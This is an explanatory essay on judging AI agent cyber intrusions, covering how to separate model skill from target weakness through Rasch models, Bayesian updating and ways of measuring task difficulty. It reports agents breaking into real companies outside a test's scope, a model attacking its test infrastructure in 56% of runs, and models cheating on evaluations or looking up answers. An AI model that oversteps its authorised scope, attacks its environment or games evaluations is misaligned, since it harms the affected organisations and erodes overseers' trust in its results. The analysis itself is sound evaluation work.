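# Separating model capability from target weakness when judging AI cyber incidents

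## What is being asked when an AI agent breaks into a system?

An AI agent is a language model with tools such as a command line, a web browser and a way to run the code it writes. The model issues a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. Given a target and a goal, an agent can attack a computer system without a person directing the individual steps. During 2026, agents did this in laboratory tests, in accidents during those tests, and on behalf of criminals. Success depends on both the agent's skill and the state of the target's defences, so knowing only that an agent got in is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

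Two cases from 2026 involved targets that differed greatly in how hard they were to break into. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise that should have involved only a fictional one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini guessed passwords at one company until it gained access, and used credentials it had found in a public repository at the other two. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network belonging to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, so the model had to find routes the designers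 had not planned.

Both agents broke in, but the Gemini cases show much more about how some companies handled their passwords than about what Gemini can do. The Zero Energy case is mainly evidence of the agent's capability rather than of weaknesses in the target.

### The vocabulary of a break-in

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working technique, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of that flaw. Many break-ins don't need a software flaw. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setup of sound software, such as an internal database left open to the internet. An exposed credential is a password or access key that somebody has left where outsiders can read it.

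A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about when an attacker uses it. No patch exists, so even a conscientious owner may be open to attack, whereas owners can fix misconfigurations and withdraw exposed credentials themselves. Zero-days also vary greatly in how hard they are to find. Experts have searched the major web browsers for years, while an obscure internal tool may never have been examined closely.

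Breaking into an organisation usually takes a series of steps, which practitioners call an attack chain. The attacker gains access to one machine, moves from ordinary user to administrator privileges there, spreads to other machines, and finally reaches the goal, often by copying data out. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed this pattern. OpenAI's own models carried it out during an evaluation. The SANS Internet Storm Center, in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, describes a chain that combined zero-days with exposed credentials. Such mixed chains are hard to grade because a single exposed credential can let the attacker skip the hardest step.

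Evaluators measure these skills on targets they build themselves. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from a system that its designers usually made vulnerable on purpose. These tasks are easy to score, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticizes them for limited complexity, a lack of realism and poor representation of defensive monitoring.

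A cyber range is a whole simulated network for practising or testing attacks. In the ranges of the AI Security Institute, experts arrange machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain that begins at the point of initial network access. Two features of this design affect what a success means:

- Starting access is the network position, credentials or information that an attacker holds at the outset. An agent that starts inside a network has not shown that it could get inside.
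- A planted attack path is a sequence of weaknesses that the designers put there for the agent to find. Its presence guarantees that a solution exists, which no real attacker can count on.

The institute's ranges have also lacked active defenders, meaning people or software that watch for an attack and respond while it is under way.

Evaluators often run these tests with safeguards disabled. The public version of a model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters look for misuse. The AI Security Institute says in its *Incident Report* that it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what a model could contribute to an attack. Such a test estimates an upper limit and does not predict what a member of the public would get from the same model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) states this limitation clearly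 for Zero Energy. The upper limit still matters because an attacker may find a way around the safeguards and a developer's own staff may run the model without them.

### Skill, defences and harm

News coverage of a break-in tends to merge three questions: what the model can do, how weak the target's defences were, and how much harm is likely.

Capability here means what a model with given tools and a given compute budget can reliably do across targets of known difficulty. The compute budget is the amount of model output, time or money that the agent may use on an attempt. Reliability matters because results can vary between attempts at the same target. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that simulates an attack on a weakly defended company. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, according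 to the AI Security Institute. A reader who heard about only one attempt would overestimate the model if that attempt was a full solve and underestimate it otherwise.

Target weakness means the flaws and missing defences that would let in even an attacker of modest ability. It is a property of the target, so it exists before the agent arrives and remains for the next intruder unless somebody repairs it.

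Harm also depends on what lies behind the defences, how many similar targets exist, who can use the agent and at what price, so it can grow without any advance in capability. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. Two months later, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In the agency's view, the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

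The agency's head, Richard Horne, had made much the same argument at the start of November. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne attributes the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for both sources of harm, since its definition of cyber-offence risk covers lower barriers to entry as well as greater impact. An agent that only tries old passwords, but does so cheaply and a million times, could be a serious danger despite having little hacking skill.

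An incident can also be strong evidence of a model's skill without causing harm. While OpenAI was testing its Astra model on known browser flaws, the model discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. Nobody outside the test was harmed, and OpenAI began disclosing the zero-days to the software's maintainers.

Headlines rarely keep these matters apart. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) traces the break-ins to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. But "escaped" in the title suggests that the model overcame a barrier, when internet access had been left available by mistake. "Hacked" could describe guessing a password or doing months of original research.

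An agent's willingness to attack is separate from its capability, but it also affects the number of incidents, so incident counts give a distorted measure of capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated OpenAI test in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without production safeguards, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs. Astra, the stronger hacker, never tried. Judging capability by the number of unauthorised break-ins would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

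### What turns on the answer

If an intruder got in with a password from a public repository, the owner should revoke the password and look for others like it, whether the intruder was an AI agent or a person. Most of the lessons that the SANS Internet Storm Center drew from the Hugging Face intrusion are also standard security practices, such as isolating whatever executes code, keeping credentials short-lived, and giving each account the least access it needs. If an agent can break into networks whose owners already follow these practices, the practices provide less protection than they used to, and safety depends more on who may use the model and under what controls.

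Someone who attributes a break-in to the model's capability when the target was weak may restrict a tool that defenders need. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first. The opposite mistake may lead someone to approve a model without the protections it needed.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The distinction has its clearest formal consequences in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling capabilities that could cause severe harm. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

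A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to cyber operations, either by automating such operations end to end against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model.

Critical also has two alternative conditions. A model with tools meets the first if, without human intervention, it can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It meets the second if, told only in general terms what the attack should achieve, it can work out a new strategy against hardened targets and carry it out "end-to-end". At this level OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified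 them.

Both conditions refer to hardened targets, which are systems that their operators have configured to recognised security practice and that have no deliberately planted way in. Gemini's break-ins meet almost no part of either condition. Guessing a password and reusing a published one involve no zero-day and no novel strategy, and a system that yields to either can hardly be called hardened. Even a thousand such break-ins would show only that a thousand systems had poor passwords. However, the break-ins do not prove that Gemini would fail the test, since a far more skilled agent might also have taken the easy way in.

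An intrusion that uses zero-days does not necessarily show that a model meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's models used several to reach Hugging Face's production database in July, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, still placed the company's previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The threshold concerns many hardened systems, while a single intrusion passes through only a few, and how well those are secured is uncertain.

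In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive the Critical designation. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers. The evidence OpenAI gave came from targets chosen for their strength. In assessments led by human experts, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and chained them together to run commands on the host machine. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control.

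That evidence is closely relevant to the zero-day condition, although one browser and one operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems. The security firm Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's success rate at zero on the top tier, "Elite", and at 39% on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How that zero fits with exploits "of all severity levels" is debatable, because severity measures the damage a flaw allows, while a tier measures how hard a challenge is to solve. Zero Energy is more directly relevant to the condition about end-to-end attacks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the institute's view that its results support the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

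The table that defines the levels separates "reasonably hardened" from "hardened" without a scale for either, so two honest assessors could disagree about which level a successful attack on the same network is evidence for.

### Who makes the judgement

Developers issue the formal ratings. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A developer may rate a model too low to release it sooner, or play up an incident to promote its models. The SANS Internet Storm Center warned after the Hugging Face incident that such disclosures also serve as marketing. Government institutes choose their own targets, but they can overrate a model if it cheats or faces no active defenders, and underrate it if they cap its compute. In *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its cyber evaluations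 and finds that raising the compute cap changes the capability it measures.

The press tends to dramatize these incidents, for the reasons visible in the Gemini headline. Incident responders may play them down because they see exposed credentials every day. The SANS commentary, for example, called the Hugging Face techniques "mundane" and cited benchmarks on which the strongest models solved only 10–20% of exploitation tasks, but those figures predate Astra.

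## How much can one break-in prove?

An analyst can use probability theory to consider an agent's skill and a target's defences together, and to calculate how much a single success should change their opinion of the agent. The result depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the target.

A successful break-in may mean that the AI agent is capable or that the target is weak, just as a correct answer on a test may mean that the pupil is able or that the question is easy. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational and psychological testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

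### Skill and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model. Georg Rasch, of the Danish Institute of Educational Research, set it out in a 1960 book, and Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, examined why it lets a tester separate the person from the question. In today's notation the formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

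Here θ (the Greek letter theta) is the agent's skill, b is the target's difficulty, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If skill equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Each additional unit of skill multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. An agent three units above a target therefore gets in about 95% of the time, and an agent three units below it about 5% of the time.

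The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranks AI models with the same formula and fits a separate scale for cyber skill, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On its charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a three-unit lead in θ is about 520 points.

The formula depends only on the difference between the agent's skill, θ, and the target's difficulty, b, so adding 10 to every agent's skill and every target's difficulty leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged. An agent that gets into a network half the time may be highly skilled and facing strong defenses, or unskilled and facing weak ones. A thousand more attempts on that network would give a very precise estimate of θ − b, but we still couldn't tell which was the case.

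Comparisons are a partial way out. The logarithm of the odds equals θ − b, so if two agents attack the same network, the gap between their log-odds is the gap between their skills, and b drops out. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has figures that illustrate this. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the weakly defended 32-step range, in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable models had managed 6 and 7 in 10. One in ten means odds of 1 to 9, and seven in ten means odds of 7 to 3, which are 21 times as high. The logarithm of 21 is about 3, so the gap in skill is roughly three units, however hard the range may be. (With ten attempts each, the estimate is a rough one.)

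Turning the gap between θ and b into a separate value for each requires a fixed point on the scale. Rasch used one question as the reference and set the other values relative to it. The difficulty scale for software tasks is likewise arbitrary up to a shift and a stretch, so Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tie it to the time each task takes a human professional. Once evaluators have estimated b for some targets, from human times or from the results of many agents, a success against one of those targets is evidence about θ itself. In most real incidents, nobody has estimated b for the system the agent broke into.

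### From a break-in to a probability

Suppose an unfamiliar agent is either modest (θ = 0) or strong (θ = 3). An analyst initially gives it a 20% chance of being strong, or odds of 1 to 4. These numbers are invented, but the three-unit gap is about as large as the one between Kimi K3 and the best models on The Last Ones.

Under Bayes' rule, the analyst updates by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the agent is strong divided by its probability if the agent is modest. For example, a weak target might have b = −3 and a hard one b = 3.

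| Observation | Probability if modest | Probability if strong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is strong, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the weak target | 95.3% | 99.8% | 1.05 | 20.7% |
| Failure on the weak target | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Success on the hard target | 4.7% | 50% | 10.5 | 72.5% |
| Failure on the hard target | 95.3% | 50% | 0.52 | 11.6% |

For the success on the hard target, multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 10.5 gives posterior odds of 2.64, so the probability that the agent is strong is 2.64 / 3.64, or 72.5%. The success on the weak target barely changes the analyst's estimate, because both kinds of agent would almost always get in. A failure there is far more informative than a success, since a strong agent would fail only about once in 400 attempts.

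The likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. An analyst who began at 5% would end at 36% after the success on the hard target, and one who began at 50% would end at 91%. They would still disagree about how likely the agent is to be strong, but they could agree that the evidence favours "strong" by about ten to one.

As b rises, the likelihood ratio for a success approaches but never exceeds exp(3), about 20. A single break-in therefore cannot raise this analyst's probability from 20% to more than about 83%, however hard the target is. Two successes on different targets with b = 3 would raise it from 20% to 96.5% if the successes are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 111.

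Evidence from successes against weak targets adds up much more slowly. About 51 successes in a row at b = −3 would be as strong evidence as one success at b = 3. The streak is evidence only because a modest agent would fail two or three times in 51 attempts, so the analyst has to be sure that nobody left out any failures.

Test designers use the same arithmetic. In the Rasch model, an attempt yields P × (1 − P) units of information about skill, where P is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 when skill matches difficulty, 0.045 when they are three units apart and 0.0025 when they are six units apart. For this reason, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) discards test items on which every model scored the same. The Kimi K3 assessment shows the benefit of a harder test. Kimi K3 and four closed models have all completed The Last Ones at least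 once, so a single completion no longer distinguishes the leading models. But on 41 tasks that involved building exploits for a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

### When nobody knows how hard the target was

An outsider reading about a break-in seldom knows b. Suppose the analyst thinks that 90% of targets like this one are weak and 10% are hard. Each probability of success is then a weighted average:

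- For a strong agent: 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.948
- For a modest agent: 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.862

The likelihood ratio falls to 1.10, and the chance that the agent is strong rises only from 20% to 21.6%.

The break-in also changes the analyst's view of the target. Averaged over both kinds of agent, break-ins succeed against 96% of weak targets and 14% of hard ones. A success therefore lowers the chance that the target was hard from 10% to 1.6%, while a failure raises it to 71%. Anyone who hears only that an agent got in should change their mind more about the target than about the agent.

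Even modest doubt about whether the target was hard weakens the evidence considerably, so this result doesn't depend on assuming so many weak targets. If weak and hard targets are equally common, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability that the agent is strong reaches 27%. For an analyst who is 90% sure that the target was hard, the probability is only 50%, compared with 72.5% under certainty. A small chance that the target was weak matters this much because even a weak agent would probably break into a weak target.

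An investigation of the target can therefore be more informative than the report of the break-in. If investigators establish that the system was hard to break into, the analyst's estimate in the 90/10 example can rise from 21.6% to 72.5% without any new information about the agent. In the Gemini cases, the guessed and published passwords showed that the targets were weak.

### The attempts that nobody hears about

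So far the analyst has known that the agent made one attempt, but in real incidents the number of attempts is often secret, and the public hears about the successes. If an agent has a chance p of success on each of k independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses this formula to measure whether a model can solve a problem given many tries. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into each of 500 targets has a 99.3% chance of breaking into at least one.

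If the targets are so hard that the modest agent has a 1% chance at each, b is about 4.6 and the strong agent's chance is 16.9%. The analyst learns that at least one attempt succeeded, and the table shows how strong that evidence is for different numbers of attempts.

| Targets attempted | At least one success if modest | At least one success if strong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is strong, afterwards |
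|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16.9% | 16.9 | 81% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 84.2% | 8.8 | 69% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 1.01 | 20% |

A true report of a break-in at a hard target is strong evidence of the agent's capability in the top row but worthless in the bottom row. It becomes useful again if the operator also discloses the failures. A modest agent would get into about 5 of 500 such targets and a strong one into about 84, so the full count would show which kind of agent it was.

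The unknown number of attempts behind a reported break-in may be spread across many operators. Many groups run agents against many systems, and even if each tries only a few, journalists will pick out the most striking success. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims may never notice a failed attack. Laboratory results have a large advantage because evaluators can report every attempt, as the AI Security Institute and CAISI did with Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts.

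The formula assumes independent attempts, which is more plausible for 500 separate companies than for 500 tries at one network. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) had agents find and repair flaws in software. The best agent succeeded in 67% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, each with that chance of success, it would have solved nearly 99% of the tasks at least once in four tries, but it solved only 79% because some tasks were beyond its ability. Repeated tries at one hard target therefore raise the chance of a lucky success less than the table suggests, though an outsider still has to know how many tries there were.

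### Success as a lower bound

A break-in shows that the agent, in the setup used that day, could do at least this much. A failed attempt doesn't show that it could do no more, because the agent may have refused, run out of compute budget or held back on purpose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and notes that a system can perform poorly at something it is able to do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that tests of behaviour give a lower bound on a system's capability, but no upper bound unless the system cooperates.

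*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail scoring also hides ability, because an agent that completes nearly the whole attack chain scores the same as one that never started. Kimi K3 failed nine times in ten on The Last Ones but reached step 17 of 32 on average.

At the conventional 95% level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. In Rasch units, this gives a lower bound on the agent's skill: θ is probably greater than b − 2.9. For the hard target in the example, the bound is just above 0, barely enough to exclude the modest agent. For the weak target, it is −5.9, which excludes no agent of interest. If b is unknown, the bound can't be placed on the scale.

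The Kimi K3 assessment reports one success in ten attempts and rightly concludes only that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

Sometimes even this minimum can't be credited to the model alone. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a flaw-finding system around a very small language model and tested it on a program with nine planted weaknesses. The full system found all nine. Without the handcrafted components, such as pattern detectors and a ready-made collection of exploits, the same model could not trigger a crash for any of them and named the right line of code for two. The full system's success was a lower bound on what the whole system could do, and most of the skill came from the people who wrote the other components.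 Similarly, when a human expert steers an agent, the result is a lower bound on what the two can do together.

An agent may also reach the goal without using the skill being tested. CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, by looking up solutions online. These successes show that the agent can search the web, but not that it could have solved the challenges itself.

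### Where the Rasch model is too simple

The Rasch model treats skill as a single number, but hacking takes several skills. In CAISI's results, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close on building exploits for known flaws, at 38% and 41%, but far apart on difficult capture-the-flag challenges, at 48% and 71%. No single gap in θ fits both results well. In the repair tasks of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four tries, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 failed every time.

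A target can also be hard for one kind of attacker and easy for another. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a code-breaking challenge that 51% of human teams and 75% of AI agents solved. It also reports that tasks that required taking apart compiled software were among the hardest for the agents. Rasch allowed that a person's parameter is "not necessarily one-dimensional", and later versions of the theory replace θ with a list of skills, weighted separately for each question. Success in a real incident is therefore evidence mainly about the skills that the attack required, so an agent that guessed its way past a login page has not shown that it can find flaws in a browser.

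Another simplification is to assume that luck matters equally on every target. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a slope that varies by item, and when the slope is low, skill has little effect on the outcome. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this version to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, they found that slopes varied about tenfold within each benchmark and rejected a common slope on all eight. Those benchmarks measure things like refusals and truthfulness, so the figures may not apply to hacking. In the worked example, though, a slope of 0.3 would reduce the likelihood ratio for success on the hard target from 10.5 to 1.7.

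The simple formula is still useful, and CAISI kept it because it is simple and predicts well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted a formula of the same one-parameter form to AI agents and their tasks. When a random successful attempt was compared with a random failed one, the fitted formula had given the successful attempt the higher chance of success about 94% of the time. But a formula that fits well on average can still mislead about one unusual target, and incidents tend to involve unusual targets.

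The formula treats outcomes as independent once skill and difficulty are fixed, but the steps in an attack chain may not be. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with b = 3. If the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio for completing both is 111. If one reused password opens both machines, getting past the first step guarantees the second, so the ratio stays at the first step's 10.5, and counting the steps separately would overstate the evidence about tenfold. Repeated runs against the same target can also be dependent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI repeatedly attempted the same software task, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Ten runs against one network therefore provide less evidence than one run against each of ten different networks.

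Rasch also restricted the model to "static situations", in which earlier answers have no influence on later ones. A break-in is hardly static, because the agent learns about the network as it goes, which makes later steps easier. Active defenders may also close the route it was using, which makes later steps harder. In either case, b changes during the attack.

Finally, the reliability of these estimates depends on the data behind them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that an ability estimate holds only for the benchmark and testing method used to produce it, and that difficulty estimates become imprecise when few models have taken the test. Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle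 security flaws, needed 140 tasks to estimate an agent's skill to its designers' target precision, even though it selects each new task to be as informative as possible.

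## How is the difficulty of a target measured?

Evaluators have four main ways to measure the difficulty of a test task, which is b in the Rasch model. They can ask experts to judge how hard the task is, time skilled people attempting it, record how soon the first team solves it in a competition, or estimate the difficulty statistically from the results of many AI models. These methods often give different results, and hardly anyone has applied them to a real organisation's network.

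### Expert labels

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down 70 of these tasks by level. Eighteen suit a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst; 25 suit an apprentice with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity; 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years; and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

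On average, AI models also succeed less often on tasks at higher levels. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 99% at practitioner level and 71.4% at expert level. Individual tasks don't always follow this order. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, when the best models still failed about half the time at apprentice level. Labels can also change meaning. The same report equates "apprentice" with less than a year of experience, so its apprentice scores may not be comparable with later ones.

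Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra, has tried to make expert judgements more consistent. Its *Introducing SOLVE* sets out a scoring system in which an assessor answers structured questions about a challenge. The answers produce scores from 0 to 10 for how hard it is to understand the code, find the flaw and build a working exploit, and for how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. The combined score stays close to the highest of these, so a challenge whose flaw is very hard to find gets a high score even if the flaw is trivial to exploit.

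Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. On logarithmic scales, the SOLVE scores explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how soon the first team solved it. That is a good result, since those two measures don't agree perfectly with each other either. But to score a challenge, the assessor has to know the flaw and the intended solution, so Irregular excludes challenges that require finding a zero-day unknown to the assessor. Real networks usually present that problem.

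### Human working time

Timing people is more objective than asking for a judgement, and it puts very different tasks on one scale, but it is expensive. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports human expert timings for just over a third of its short tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the others. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

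Working time also combines the amount of work with the skill it requires. Forty routine half-hour steps and one very difficult puzzle can each take an expert 20 hours, but an agent that never gets tired may find the routine steps much easier. AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones, its weakly defended range, doesn't show how those hours divide between routine work and hard problems.

Competitions already produce solving times. Cybench rates each of its 40 tasks by how long the first team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. But a first-solve time is the time of the fastest team, so it depends partly on how many teams compete. Suppose each team's solving time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 hours. If ten teams start together, the first will finish after one hour on average, and if 100 do, after six minutes. Real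 tasks have some minimum time, which limits the effect, but a challenge will still tend to look easier if more teams attempt it.

Solve times can also overstate a challenge's difficulty. Irregular points out that teams may leave a challenge until later because it is worth few points or because it is night in their time zone. The clock also keeps running while a computer runs a long calculation that needs no further thought. And since contests attract teams of different ability, an hour in one contest may not indicate the same difficulty as an hour in another.

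These errors carry over into estimates of what AI can do. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take a second to challenges that take hours, and relied mainly on Cybench's times to estimate how long other competition tasks take. The resulting estimates for AI models were far lower than those for software engineering. In reply to a commenter, Peters agreed that the first-solve times could be a significant part of the reason. If a task that takes a typical expert five hours has a recorded time of one hour, a model that solves it is credited with only one hour of work.

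Even an accurate human completion time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out what a compiled program does, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert might need about 12 hours, Digital Today reported, or about 70 times as long. A model that solves a task quickly once may still fail on most attempts, but GPT-5.5 was also reliable on long tasks. Of the six AISI tasks with estimated human times of over eight hours, it solved five on every attempt under the institute's usual compute budget. It always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

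Evaluators also cannot correct human times by dividing them all by the same number. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compared an agent called CAI with human experts on 54 capture-the-flag challenges. CAI was 799 times as fast on "Very Easy" challenges, but its advantage almost disappeared on the harder ones. Difficulty therefore rose more steeply for CAI than human times suggested, while at least one long task was much easier for GPT-5.5 than its human time suggested.

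A human baseline also goes out of date as people get better tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes challenges that were very difficult for novices and technically trained people, even when they had eight hours and a leading chatbot from August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of the same challenges by using an AI agent.

### From working times to a time horizon

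AISI uses human times to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that first applied it to software tasks:

1. Give each task a length t, the time that a human expert would need.
2. Run the model on every task several times with the same compute budget. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
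3. Fit a curve that relates success to task length.
4. Find the length at which the curve passes through the chosen reliability, such as 80%.

A standard form of the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(ln H − ln t)))

H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, ln is the natural logarithm, and s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with an added slope, where the logarithm of human time is the difficulty and the logarithm of H is the skill.

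Setting P to 80% gives t = H / 4^(1/s). If s is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If s is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. Two reports can therefore give very different horizons for the same model and both be correct, because they use different success rates.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means that with 2.5 million tokens, the model should succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection.

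AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025, this gave a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate for progress since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Horizons grow about 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

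Other researchers found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. In May 2026, the institute could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A curve fitted to such results doesn't show the task length at which success starts to fall, so the upper end of the horizon estimate is mostly guesswork. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate horizons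 for the newest models.

Updating the doubling time would require longer tasks, and designers have trouble predicting how long a new test will stay difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Horizons also depend on the compute budget, which limits what can be inferred from them about an attack. The AI Security Institute found that raising the token limit meaningfully raises horizons, and its range tests allow up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit it uses for horizons. A criminal group may use even more. If an agent with a published horizon of three hours breaks into a network that would take an expert 30 hours to breach, the group may simply have paid for a longer attempt.

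### Difficulty from models' own results

Statisticians can estimate difficulty from a table of AI results instead of human times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* includes such a table, with a row for each of 8 models and a column for each of 40 tasks. Each cell gives the fraction of the task's subtasks that the model solved. A program looks for the model skills and task difficulties that make these results most probable. In the simplest case, where every AI model tries every task once and either passes or fails, a statistical method called the Rasch model ranks the tasks by how many AI models solved them.

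This measures difficulty for AI directly, but eight models provide little data. If eight equally skilled models try a task and four solve it, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 16% to 84%. That range spans more than three units on the Rasch scale, which is wider than the gap between Kimi K3 and the best models on The Last Ones. More attempts by the same models help only partly, because a model's repeated attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together.

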